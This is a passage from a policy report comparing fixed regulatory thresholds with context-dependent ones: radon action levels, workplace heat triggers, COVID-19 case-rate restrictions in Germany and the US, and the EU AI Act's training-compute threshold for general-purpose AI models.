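They also disagreed about cost. Lantz and colleagues cited a 1999 analysis that put the cost of testing all homes and repairing those above 4 at about $3 million per death prevented, in 1993 dollars. That is perhaps $7 million today, less than the $10 million or so that federal agencies are willing to pay. People who have never smoked get only about a third of the average benefit, so preventing a death among them would cost roughly $20 million. Conrath and Pawel argued that newer risk models would halve the 1999 estimate. If so, the cost per death prevented is well below what agencies will pay on average, and roughly equal to it for people who have never smoked. Lantz and colleagues answered that fewer Americans smoke now, so each repair prevents fewer deaths.

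The EPA scientists' better argument is that a repair protects everyone who later lives in the house, and people buy and sell homes without regard to who smokes. A non-smoker who doesn't repair a house at 7 pCi/L may later sell it to a family of smokers. This also weakens the point that frequent movers gain little from repairing any one house, because the next occupants get the rest of the benefit as long as somebody keeps the radon-reduction system running.

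Many households also include both smokers and non-smokers, such as a smoker living with a partner who has never smoked and children who may or may not start. Even the partner's risk is uncertain, because second-hand smoke causes lung cancer but may slightly reduce the dose from radon. Radon's decay products stick to smoke particles, and larger particles deliver less radiation to the lungs. When BEIR VI came out, nobody had formally studied the combined effect of radon and second-hand smoke in people.

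One test gives a regulator a reasonable idea of a house's radon level for years, although the level varies somewhat. If the action level depended on smoking, the regulator would have to keep asking whether the occupants smoke, and a seller or landlord who wanted to avoid a repair would have a reason to give the wrong answer. England's building regulator raised a similar objection to classifying blocks of flats by their residents' health.

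These are good reasons to keep smoking out of building codes and rules for landlords, but they are weaker reasons against giving households different advice. A family knows whether anyone at home smokes and has no reason to misreport it when applying the advice itself. The EPA already publishes separate risk tables for smokers and for people who have never smoked, with the same action level in both. It could, for example, tell smokers to fix their homes at 3 pCi/L, while reminding everyone else that later occupants may smoke.

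People may not follow radon advice that takes smoking into account. Conrath and Pawel cite research showing that non-smokers often assume a warning that mentions smoking does not apply to them, while smokers tend to ignore it. But under a single action level in Britain, homeowners who had never smoked were about twice as likely as current smokers to repair a home with high radon, although they had much less to gain.

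## Heat at work: one temperature trigger or a limit that depends on the worker

How long someone has been on the job is one of the most important influences on how much a given temperature endangers them. Employers already have that information on file, whereas a radon regulator would have trouble finding out who smokes.

Heat killed 1,042 American workers between 1992 and 2022, about 34 a year, according to official figures in Inside Climate News' *OSHA proposed heat protections for workers* (2026). In August 2024 OSHA, the agency behind the chemical safety standard, proposed the first national rule on heat at work. Most of its duties would begin at a heat index of 80°F. The heat index combines air temperature and humidity to estimate how hot the weather feels. *Latest On OSHA's Heat Standard* (Heidingsfelder, 2026) lists the main duties, which at 80°F would require employers to provide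 water and shaded rest areas. Above 90°F, employers would also have to give 15-minute breaks at least every two hours and monitor workers more closely.

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, recommends a heat limit that depends on how hard people are working and whether their bodies have adjusted to the heat. NIOSH cannot enforce the limits it recommends.

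### Two measures of heat

The heat index is easy to get from a weather forecast. Air at 90°F has a heat index of 91°F at 40% humidity and 105°F at 70%, because sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air. But the formula assumes a person in light clothing walking in the shade with a light breeze. Direct sunlight can raise the heat index by up to 13.5°F, according to OSHA, and weather stations can't measure the heat from tar or ovens at a work site, or how much a trench blocks the wind.

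NIOSH uses wet bulb globe temperature (WBGT), which combines three thermometers. One has a wet bulb that cools by evaporation, as sweating skin does, so it reads higher when the air is humid or still. Another sits inside a black copper globe that absorbs heat from the sun or a furnace. The third measures ordinary air temperature. OSHA's *Heat Stress* (2017), a manual for inspectors, gives the formulas:

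- Outdoors: WBGT = 0.7 × wet bulb + 0.2 × globe + 0.1 × air
- Indoors: WBGT = 0.7 × wet bulb + 0.3 × globe

On a sunny building site with a wet-bulb temperature of 24°C, a globe temperature of 45°C and an air temperature of 32°C, the WBGT is 29.0°C. An awning that lowered only the globe temperature, to 32°C, would reduce the WBGT to 26.4°C but would not change the heat index in the forecast. The wet-bulb temperature counts for most of the WBGT, so the WBGT is usually below the air temperature, and a WBGT of 80°F is much more dangerous than a heat index of 80°F.

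### The NIOSH limits

Muscles give off heat, so someone doing hard work can tolerate less heat from outside. NIOSH's *Occupational Exposure to Heat and Hot Environments*, published in 2016, expresses this in two formulas, where M is the body's heat production in watts:

- Workers used to the heat: limit in °C WBGT = 56.7 − 11.5 log₁₀(M)
- Other workers: limit in °C WBGT = 59.9 − 14.1 log₁₀(M)

For light work at 180 watts, log₁₀(M) is 2.255, so the limit for a worker used to the heat is 56.7 − 25.9, or about 30.8°C. For heavy work at 415 watts, log₁₀(M) is 2.618, so the limit for a new worker is 59.9 − 36.9, or about 23.0°C. The table applies both formulas to the standard work categories in OSHA's manual.

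| Work | M | Limit if used to the heat | Limit if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (standing, light arm work) | 180 W | 30.8°C (87°F) | 28.1°C (83°F) |
| Moderate (normal walking, some lifting) | 300 W | 28.2°C (83°F) | 25.0°C (77°F) |
| Heavy (carrying heavy materials) | 415 W | 26.6°C (80°F) | 23.0°C (73°F) |
| Very heavy (pick and shovel) | 520 W | 25.5°C (78°F) | 21.6°C (71°F) |

These limits apply to continuous work, and NIOSH allows higher ones for people who rest for part of each hour. OSHA's manual also accounts for clothing, adding 3°C to the measured WBGT for double-layer clothing and 11°C for a suit that traps sweat.

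Getting used to the heat, or acclimatisation, takes 7 to 14 days of gradually longer exposure. Among other effects, it lets people safely sweat more. NIOSH reprints a draft international standard that allows up to 650 grams of sweat an hour for people who are not acclimatised and 1,040 for those who are. After a week or more away from the heat, workers typically need two or three days to readjust.

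The limits come from experiments on mine rescue workers. At each level of effort, researchers looked for the hottest conditions in which 95% of people could keep their body temperature steady. So a few healthy people may overheat even at the limit.

A few degrees can greatly increase the risk of heat stroke. Researchers in South Africa's deep mines estimated the chance that a worker's body temperature would reach 40°C, when fatal heat stroke is an imminent danger. On an older scale called effective temperature, the chance was one in a million at 34.6°C and about one in three at 36.6°C. NIOSH warns that these figures, from air at nearly 100% humidity, may not apply elsewhere. Still, risk in the mine data appears to rise much faster than in the simple model, where harm was proportional to the proxy, so a limit that is 3°C too high for some workers could be a serious error.

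OSHA's proposal would also accept the NIOSH limits as triggers. The American Horse Council's *Heat Thresholds* (2024), a summary for the horse industry, explains that the lower NIOSH limit could replace a heat index of 80°F and the higher one 90°F. If employers can choose, those with light work have a reason to buy a WBGT meter, because their duties may then start later, while those who put new labourers on heavy work have a reason to keep using the forecast.

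### Scoring both triggers on the same 25 illnesses

*Evaluation of Occupational Exposure Limits for Heat Stress in Outdoor Workers* (Tustin, Lamson and colleagues, 2018) tested the NIOSH limits on real cases. The OSHA and NIOSH team started with 66 heat illnesses from 2011 to 2016 on which OSHA's local offices had asked for medical advice. They excluded 32 indoor cases, six near a heat source and three with missing information, which left 25 outdoor illnesses, 14 of them fatal.

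For each case they estimated the WBGT from the nearest weather station's records, adjusted it for clothing and classified the person's workload. Workers counted as unacclimatised if they had started the job in the previous two weeks or had just returned from more than a week away. The lower limit applied to these workers and to anyone with a personal risk factor such as obesity or heart disease. A trigger's sensitivity is the share of cases in which conditions reached it.

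Tustin and colleagues also published the heat index for every case, so the same test can be applied to any heat-index trigger. The counts below for 80°F and 90°F come from those values.

| Trigger | Deaths caught | Non-fatal illnesses caught |
|---|---|---|
| NIOSH limit | 14 of 14 (100%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Heat index of 80°F | 14 of 14 (100%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Heat index of 85°F | 14 of 14 (100%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
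| Heat index of 90°F | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

They recommended a heat index of 85°F as a screening threshold when WBGT is unavailable. In this report's terms, this would be a first filter, because they suggested following it with extra precautions that could include a WBGT assessment. They also criticised OSHA's existing guidance, which described a heat index below 91°F as "lower" risk unless other factors were present. Six of the 14 deaths happened below 91°F.

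The four deaths that a 90°F trigger would have missed all occurred at a heat index of 86°F. Three of the victims were not acclimatised to the heat. The fourth was, but was doing heavy work in clothing so impermeable that the researchers added 11°C to the wet-bulb globe temperature (WBGT) to account for it. A more accurate heat index would not have helped, because the trigger did not account for the worker's acclimatisation or clothing.

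The same list shows how much information the NIOSH limit needs. If we use the standard wattages and ignore personal risk factors, which an employer may not know about, the limit still catches all 14 deaths and misses only one more of the non-fatal cases. But if the limit for acclimatised workers is applied to everyone, it misses two of the deaths, and two more are so close to the limit that rounding could change the result. Knowing who was new therefore mattered more in these cases than knowing anyone's medical history.

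With only 14 deaths in the sample, even a perfect score is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 77%. The cases also came from requests for medical advice, so they may not be typical. Some long-serving workers may have been misclassified as acclimatised during the first heat wave of the year.

### False alarms

The 80°F trigger is more sensitive than the NIOSH limit, but a 50°F trigger would be too. The study included only people who fell ill, so it can't show how often each trigger would apply on days when nobody was in danger. The three illnesses that the NIOSH limit missed also show the benefit of being less cautious with some people. All three workers were acclimatised, had no known risk factors and were doing light or moderate work, and all three survived.

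Evidence on false alarms is limited. NIOSH cites four studies suggesting that limits of this kind may be "unnecessarily restrictive", but doesn't give a false-alarm rate. In 2016 it also withdrew a separate ceiling on heat exposure because acclimatised people were living and working above it without harm. This suggests that a single low trigger produces many false alarms among experienced workers in hot places.

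Whether these false alarms matter depends on what the trigger requires. The proposal would cover about 36 million people, according to OSHA's *Biden-Harris administration's proposed rule to protect indoor, outdoor workers* (2024). If it prevented all 34 recorded deaths a year, and preventing each one was worth $10 million, the benefit would be about $9 a year for each worker covered. At $20 an hour, that would pay for fewer than two 15-minute breaks a year.

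However, three in four workplace heat deaths happen in the first week of work, according to *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can* (Garza, 2026). Suppose one worker in five starts a new job in hot weather each year. The benefit from preventing deaths would then be about $35 for each new worker's first week, enough to pay for seven breaks, and little more than $2 a year for each other worker. The true benefits are larger, because these figures leave out thousands of illnesses and injuries a year and the official count may miss many deaths, but the benefit would probably still be much larger for new workers. This suggests a low temperature trigger for water and shade, which cost little, and a trigger for paid breaks that depends on the worker.

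### Objections to a national trigger

Representative Mark Messmer of Indiana, who introduced a bill to block the rule, calls it "rigid" and "one-size-fits-all" and would leave the matter to the states. The argument that climates differ has some force. In a Phoenix summer the heat index can pass 80°F almost every day, so the trigger would not help an employer identify the worst days. In a cooler state, 85°F in May might come before anyone on a crew had adjusted to the heat.

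A hot local climate does not show that a particular worker has adjusted to the heat. In 2023, a 28-year-old man collapsed and died on a Florida farm a day after arriving from Mexico on a work visa, Inside Climate News reports. A higher temperature trigger for Florida, on the grounds that people there are used to the heat, would have given him less protection.

NIOSH describes a heat alert that managers can base on local weather data, without asking about any worker's history. A company could declare an alert when the forecast high is at least 95°F, or when it is at least 90°F and 9°F hotter than the high on any of the previous three days. The second condition identifies sudden heat, to which even experienced workers may not have adjusted.

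The heat index is harder to apply to indoor work, because an outdoor forecast is a poor guide to the heat in a factory with a furnace. When NIOSH inspected a glass bottle plant, the WBGT was 30.7°C in the department that formed the bottles and 21.3°C in the nearby break room. OSHA's proposal covers indoor work but exempts indoor sites below 80°F and sedentary indoor jobs, according to Lathrop GPM's *Proposed OSHA Rule Hopes to Turn Down the Heat*. The second exemption accounts for workload, but only by whether a job is sedentary. Tustin and colleagues excluded indoor cases, so their scores don't show how well either trigger works indoors.

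The main practical objection to the NIOSH formula is that a foreman cannot measure how many watts a roofer's body produces. Choosing one of four workload categories is much easier, but mistakes are still possible. Under the formulas, calling heavy work moderate sets the limit 1.6°C too high for an acclimatised worker and 2.0°C too high for a new one. Treating a new worker as acclimatised sets it between 2.7°C and 3.9°C too high, depending on the work. Employers can avoid most of this larger error by checking the worker's start date, although someone who has just left another hot job may already be acclimatised.

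Other differences between people are harder to observe. In one set of studies that NIOSH describes, acclimatised people with low physical work capacity had a 5% risk of reaching a body temperature of 40°C, compared with 0.05% for fitter people. The NIOSH limit doesn't account for fitness, and an employer would need an exercise test to measure it. Extreme effort can also kill in mild weather. A 26-year-old firefighter collapsed at the end of a 4.4-mile training run and died five days later. The temperature during the run was 73°F, and neither of OSHA's heat-index triggers would have applied.

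OSHA's proposal uses the same trigger for newcomers but requires employers to help new and returning workers acclimatise. Heidingsfelder reports that employers particularly object to this requirement, including its "20% acclimatization period". If a new worker spends 20% of a normal shift in the heat on the first day and 20 percentage points more each following day, the employer loses two full days of hot work. At $20 an hour, that costs $320 for each recruit with no cooler job to do, far more than the $35 estimated above. The schedule is easier to justify for heavy work on very hot days than for every new worker at 80°F.

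A cheaper approach would be to start the 90°F protections at 80°F for new workers. In the Tustin cases, this would have given three of the four people who died below 90°F breaks and closer monitoring. The man in the impermeable clothing would still have needed a rule about clothing.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

No federal heat rule is in force. OSHA had received more than 47,000 comments on its proposal by March 2026, as Heidingsfelder notes. The agency is considering a less restrictive version, according to KBIA's *Missouri outdoor workers face growing heat risks with federal protections in flux* (2026). In the summer it said it intended to publish a revised proposal by the end of the year and a final rule by October 2027, but neither date is binding. It can't freely rewrite the rule at the last stage, because a final rule must legally be a logical outgrowth of the proposal.

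A House committee approved Messmer's bill in July on a party-line vote. The bill will lapse in early January unless the current Congress passes it.

For now, OSHA relies on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. Its 2022 enforcement programme allowed inspections whenever the heat index reached 80°F, using that figure as a first filter. National Law Review's *OSHA's Heat Program to Expire While Heat Standard Stalls* reports about 7,000 heat inspections between April 2022 and December 2024. They led to 1,392 letters warning employers of a hazard, about one for every five inspections, but only 60 citations under the general duty, fewer than one per hundred. Citations were probably rare because the general duty is harder to enforce than a fixed trigger.

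OSHA renewed its heat inspection programme for five years in April 2026 and dropped the numerical target for inspections. Inspectors now make random visits to high-risk industries on days when the National Weather Service has issued a heat advisory or warning. They also record wind, humidity and the work people are doing, according to National Law Review's *OSHA Revives National Emphasis Program for Heat-Related Illness* (2026). Failure to acclimatise new workers is one of the main grounds for a citation, as National Law Review's *Still Hot in Here* explains. This stopgap programme therefore takes more account of context than the proposed triggers do, but it leaves employers less certain about what they must do.

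Several states have their own rules. AIHA lists these triggers:

| State | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Maryland, Oregon | Heat index of 80°F, indoors and outdoors |
| Washington | 80°F outdoors, with more duties at 90°F and 100°F |
| Colorado | 80°F for farm work, with more duties at 95°F |
| Minnesota | Indoors: 86°F for light work, 80°F for moderate, 77°F for heavy |

Minnesota's rule sets three heat limits based on how heavy the work is, and it is simple enough to print on a poster. The limit is 9°F lower for heavy work than for light work, close to the drop in the NIOSH limits. However, the rule applies the same three limits to new and experienced workers.

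Washington is considering an indoor heat rule. Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Schedules Public Meetings on Possible Indoor Heat Rule for Workers* (2026) reports that regulators will share a preliminary draft before holding more meetings in 2027. Missouri has no heat standard of its own, while Texas and Florida have barred their cities and counties from setting one.

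## COVID-19 restrictions triggered by case rates

In 2021, vaccines and infections made whole populations less vulnerable to COVID-19 within months, much as two weeks of getting used to the heat lets a worker safely work in temperatures that would have been dangerous on the first day. Governments that had tied restrictions to case rates had to decide whether a given rate still indicated the same level of danger.

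Germany's federal "emergency brake" law, which came into force on 23 April 2021, imposed and lifted COVID-19 restrictions automatically. *Federal pandemic emergency brake I* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court ruling that later upheld the law, describes how it worked. The proxy was the number of newly reported infections per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days. If it exceeded 100 in a city or district on three consecutive days, restrictions began there two days later. They ended two days after the rate had stayed below 100 for five consecutive working days. A single unusual day's figure therefore could not switch the restrictions on or off.

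People could not leave home between 10 pm and 5 am, except for reasons such as work, a medical emergency or, until midnight, exercising alone. Members of a household could meet only one person from outside it, plus that person's young children. Shops, restaurants, sport and culture also faced limits. The broadcaster DW reported that schools had to stop classroom teaching at a higher rate, 165.

Parliament used case rates for two reasons. It assumed that local health offices could no longer contain the virus by tracing each patient's contacts once the case rate passed 100. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) accepted this reason in an earlier decision. Parliament also wanted early warning of pressure on hospitals. Tracing the contacts of 100 patients takes about as much work whether or not the patients are vaccinated, but vaccinated patients can need far fewer hospital beds.

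### The same case rate with fewer people in hospital

Only 6.9% of Germans had received two vaccine doses when parliament adopted the brake, but by mid-September more than 60% had. Vaccinated people who catch the virus are much less likely to become seriously ill. The oldest people also got the vaccine first, so a growing share of cases occurred among younger people, who need hospital care less often.

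In Germany, the number of intensive care patients for a given case rate fell during 2021. On 22 April, the country had 5,049 COVID-19 patients in intensive care and a national case rate of about 160. In the autumn wave, the case rate peaked at about 450, and the number of patients in intensive care then peaked at just under 5,000. A case rate of 100 therefore corresponded to about 3,100 intensive care patients in April and about 1,100 in the autumn. In the simple model, m had fallen by almost two-thirds, so a threshold of 100 in April was equivalent to one of about 280 by the end of the year. This comparison is rough because the autumn wave involved a different variant and Germany was testing different groups of people.

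The same arithmetic applies to hospital admissions. American data in the CDC's *Scientific Rationale summary COVID 19 Community Levels* (2022) matched 100 weekly cases per 100,000 people with six to ten admissions. Suppose 100 cases lead to 8 admissions when nobody is vaccinated. If half of all cases later occur in vaccinated people, who are a fifth as likely to need hospital care, the 50 unvaccinated cases lead to 4 admissions and the 50 vaccinated ones to 0.8. The total is then 4.8, and it would take about 167 cases to produce the original 8.

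As immunity grew, the German government exempted vaccinated and recovered people from the curfew and the limits on private meetings from May, but it left the threshold at 100. Restrictions would still have begun at that case rate in a district where most people were vaccinated. The damage was limited because the law expired on 30 June, before the relationship between cases and serious illness had changed very much.

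### Germany's switch to hospital admissions

In September 2021 the German parliament changed the law under which the states set their own restrictions. The main measure became the number of people admitted to hospital with COVID-19 per 100,000 inhabitants in seven days. The states also had to consider case rates, intensive care capacity and vaccination. A legal paper from the research service of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, examines cases, admissions and intensive care beds as separate measures of the threat.

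Hospital admissions measure severe illness more directly than cases do, so they need less adjustment for immunity. But they come later than cases, and Germany's counting method added a further delay. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, assigned each admission to the week in which the patient's infection had been reported. If someone tested positive on the 1st and entered hospital on the 10th, they were missing from the figure published on the 8th, and the institute later added them to that earlier week. Slow paperwork delayed the counting of other admissions. The latest figure was always too low, and the institute published a separate estimate of the final number.

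In November federal and state leaders agreed on stricter rules at admission rates of 3, 6 and 9. If the published figure included only half of the admissions eventually reported, a state would appear to reach 3 when its true rate was already 6. In a growing epidemic, this undercount delays the trigger by the time the epidemic takes to double in size. A regulator could correct for the undercount by halving the threshold if it were constant, but reporting delays get longer when hospitals and health offices are busiest.

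Case rates stayed in use. *Brandenburg tightens corona measures* (2021), the town of Rüdersdorf's copy of a state press release, describes new restrictions from 24 November. Brandenburg's case rate had passed 600, and three of its districts were above a new threshold of 1,000. By the intensive care comparison above, a rate of 600 in late 2021 was about as serious as 210 in April. Vaccination had made each case less dangerous, but there were so many more cases that hospitals were still reaching their limits.

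### Why the court accepted case rates

On 30 November 2021, the Constitutional Court announced its decision on the emergency brake. By then some regions had more than 1,000 weekly cases per 100,000 people, a level that Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final decisions on the Federal Emergency Brake* calls "previously unimaginable". The complainants argued, among other things, that the restrictions were disproportionate. The court had asked medical and scientific bodies whether the case rate in general, and a rate of 100 in particular, could show that hospitals were in danger of being overwhelmed.

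The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints. It accepted that case rates gave the earliest warning of a rise in infections and, once the characteristics of the dominant variant were taken into account, an early indication of hospital pressure and deaths. The Robert Koch Institute published the rates every day, and the public could easily understand them. The court held that choosing 100 as the threshold was within parliament's discretion. It also concluded that applying the rule to areas smaller than a district would have restricted fewer people but been less effective.

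The court applied a lenient test. Under German constitutional law, a measure is suitable if it could possibly achieve its aim, and the court judged parliament's forecast by what was known in April. Too few people were fully vaccinated then for immunity to have made much difference to a national threshold. The ruling shows that parliament could reasonably choose case rates at that time, but it provides little evidence about whether another measure would have worked better.

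The court also said that a law that is valid at first can become unconstitutional if the assumptions behind it stop being true. The longer a measure stays in force, the less a legislature may rely on an uncertain forecast, provided that better information is available. The judges did not have to apply this principle to the brake, because it had lasted only ten weeks. But it legally requires lawmakers to keep checking whether their assumptions still hold. An expiry date does something similar more simply, since parliament has to look at the evidence again before it can renew the law.

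### The American change of February 2022

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had been sorting counties into four levels of transmission. According to a CDC table, a county was in the highest level if it had at least 100 weekly cases per 100,000 people, the same figure as in Germany, or if at least 10% of tests were positive. If the two measures gave different levels, the CDC used the higher one. It advised everyone in counties at the top two levels, "substantial" and "high", to wear a mask in indoor public places.

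After the Omicron variant arrived, these levels barely distinguished one place from another, because more than 97% of counties were in the top two, according to the CDC slides. The slides also suggest that, at a given case rate, COVID-19 patients took up about half as many hospital beds where more people were vaccinated.

On 25 February 2022 the agency introduced Community Levels, which combined cases, hospital admissions and the share of staffed hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. The agency first checked whether a county had at least 200 weekly cases per 100,000 people. This determined which cut-offs it applied to admissions and bed use, and the county received the higher of the two resulting levels.

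| Weekly cases per 100,000 | Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | Weekly admissions per 100,000 | under 10 | 10 to 19.9 | 20 or more |
| Under 200 | Beds with COVID-19 patients | under 10% | 10% to 14.9% | 15% or more |
| 200 or more | Weekly admissions per 100,000 | not possible | under 10 | 10 or more |
| 200 or more | Beds with COVID-19 patients | not possible | under 10% | 10% or more |

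This threshold is conditional because the number of admissions that makes a county "high" falls from 20 to 10 when there are many cases. The CDC kept cases in the formula as an early sign of strain on hospitals, especially at the start of a surge. The formula does not include vaccination, but the National Association of Counties' *CDC releases new framework to measure the impact of COVID-19 in counties* mentions it among the local circumstances that communities could weigh for themselves.

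The agency now advised everyone to mask indoors only in counties at the high level. About 37% of counties were at that level at the launch, so roughly 60% of the country's 3,220 counties, or about 1,900, lost that advice. The Omicron wave was fading, but most of these counties would have kept the advice longer under the old table.

### How much warning the new levels gave

Health policy researchers Joshua Salomon of Stanford and Alyssa Bilinski of Brown evaluated the new levels in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2022. They assessed a "high" level as doctors assess a diagnostic test, by measuring how well it predicted a high death rate three weeks later. According to 2 Minute Medicine's summary, *The CDC implements a community level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy*, areas averaged 2.6 deaths per 100,000 people a week three weeks after becoming high. Nationally, that rate would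 be about 1,200 deaths a day.

Lower cut-offs for cases or admissions were more sensitive than the CDC's but less specific, meaning they stayed off in a smaller share of safer periods. Which is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Salomon called the new system "a very late trigger" in an article that Naked Capitalism's *The CDC’s New Guidelines on Covid Risk and Masking Send Confounding Signals* (2022) reprinted. Three weeks' warning was short because people usually die some weeks after catching the virus. Most of those who would die within three weeks of the trigger had probably caught it already, so new precautions could do little for them. A county that waited for the high level could limit the later part of a wave but could not prevent deaths from reaching that rate.

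The CDC's advice was mostly about masks, which restrict people much less than a curfew does. That is a good reason to use a lower cut-off and accept more false alarms. But under the old levels, the CDC had advised masking almost everywhere nearly all the time, and people may stop paying attention to advice that never changes.

### Thresholds that move with the data

What a given rate of hospital admissions indicates also changes over time. In *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023) tested fixed triggers on data from American states and counties. They counted mortality as high if it exceeded one death per 100,000 people a week, roughly the peak in a severe season for flu and similar viruses. They chose the best cut-offs using data from April to December 2021 and then tried them on the first nine months of 2022.

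For states, the best fixed triggers were 83% to 87% accurate in the first period but only 45% to 68% accurate in the second. A trigger of five weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 was the most accurate admission cut-off in three of the quarters studied, at above 90%, but the least accurate in the middle two quarters of 2022, when it was right less than half the time. Omicron and growing immunity had made death less likely even among people admitted to hospital. Germany's switch to admissions therefore made its trigger less dependent on immunity but could not have removed that dependence.

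Bilinski and colleagues addressed this by recalculating the threshold every week. Their method takes the most recent weeks for which deaths three weeks later are already known and estimates how the indicators related to those deaths. It then applies that relationship to current figures to estimate the probability p of high mortality in three weeks. If a miss is w times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when p·w > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + w). A government should therefore act when p is above one-half if it considers the two errors equally bad, above one-third if it considers a miss twice as bad, and above two-thirds if it considers a false alarm twice as bad.

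These moving thresholds were 77% to 83% accurate in 2022, well above the fixed ones. Versions that used only admissions and the current death rate did as well as versions that also used cases and bed use. In 2023, the CDC made a similar change, replacing Community Levels with levels based only on admissions. The CDC found that the two systems had classified fewer than 1% of counties differently since April 2022.

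A threshold that changes every week is less predictable than one written into a law, and officials who keep changing it may seem to be changing the rules arbitrarily. Publishing the formula in advance would help, as would changing the threshold less often. A version that Bilinski and colleagues updated only every three months performed just slightly worse.

### Early measures and close measures

Cases rise first, then hospital admissions, then deaths. The earlier indicators leave more time to act but drift out of date faster. During exponential growth, we can compare delay and drift directly because both can be expressed in days.

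Suppose each case has become 2.7 times less dangerous, roughly the change in the German intensive care figures. An epidemic takes about 1.4 doubling times to grow by a factor of 2.7, so an outdated case threshold will start restrictions that much too early. An admissions threshold with the right value might start them ten days late, because patients are admitted some time after testing positive and admissions take time to be reported.

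| Doubling time | Outdated case threshold acts too early by | Growth of the epidemic during a ten-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 7 days | 4 times |
| 10 days | 14 days | 2 times |
| 30 days | 43 days | 1.3 times |

When cases rise quickly, using an outdated case threshold causes a week of unnecessary restrictions, while waiting for hospital admissions to rise lets the epidemic quadruple. In a slow wave, the outdated threshold may cause six weeks of unnecessary curfew, and waiting ten days for admissions makes little difference. If cases level off between the outdated threshold and the correct one, the unnecessary restrictions last until the rate falls or someone changes the rule. Germany's law of April 2021 was therefore easier to justify during a rapid rise than it would have been during a long plateau among vaccinated people.

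Community Levels are a compromise between the two. Halving the admissions cut-off when cases are high brings the trigger forward by one doubling time, which is a few days in a fast wave and a month in a slow one. But the 200-case threshold for this change can become outdated like any other. Home testing also made it less reliable, because people who tested themselves often did not appear in the official count, so a reported rate of 200 represented more infections than before. This is a measurement fault rather than a missing moderator, and it works in the opposite direction from immunity.

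Moving thresholds have their own delay, because officials must wait three weeks to learn how many people died. In simulations, these thresholds did worse than fixed ones when waves were extremely sharp. They also depend on prompt reports of deaths, which many American counties had begun to publish less often by 2023. Bilinski and colleagues describe such triggers as a "fire alarm" for a surge that has already begun. They suggest that governments might need to act before their own data showed any change if an unusually deadly variant appeared abroad.

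## The European Union's compute threshold for AI models

The European Union's threshold for AI models is a fixed amount of computation. It is going out of date because developers can now build a more capable model with that amount than they could when lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. A model at the threshold can therefore pose more danger than before, whereas a case rate of 100 indicated less danger at the end of 2021 than it had in April, because vaccines had made each infection milder on average.

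The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. If a company trains one with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The company must then test the model and reduce the risks it finds.

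According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the Act originally classified AI systems by their context. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were negotiating, so they added separate rules for general-purpose models and used training compute to decide which models those rules covered. The Act therefore contains both a threshold based on one number and rules based on how people use AI.

### How to estimate training compute

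A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine its output. It learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backward to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

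training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Austria's telecoms regulator gives the same estimate, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text would fall just below the threshold, at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

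The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let companies estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One example assumes an Nvidia H100 chip that can do 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $11 million, which many companies besides the very richest could now afford.

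The guidelines allow an estimate to be off by 30%, which matters little when training runs differ by factors of ten or more. Deciding which computation to count is harder. Companies should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company uses another model to write 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation used to write all 100. It doesn't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of separate models that teach or grade the new one.

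The Commission also needs a way to check the figures. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring companies to report both estimates, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. They doubt that regulators could reliably find undeclared training runs without new legal powers or international agreements.

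### What a company must do above the line

The Act's legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute is only a proxy for them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies have to reserve chips well before a large training run, so the guidelines call for an estimate of training compute before the main run begins. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it has been trained, much as England's building regulator sees the height of a tower on the plans.

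The company then has four main duties. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks for as long as the model is in use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

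The Commission began enforcement in late August by asking companies for information about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 of them, including Chinese firms, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean it suspects them of breaking the law.

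### What changes capability at the same compute

Imagining a perfect measurement of the hazard, as in the test at the start of this report, helps to sort the factors that the compute threshold leaves out. Here the hazard is what a model can do. A perfect measure of capability would remove the errors caused by better data, better algorithms or extra tools, but not those that arise because two equally capable models have different users or safeguards.

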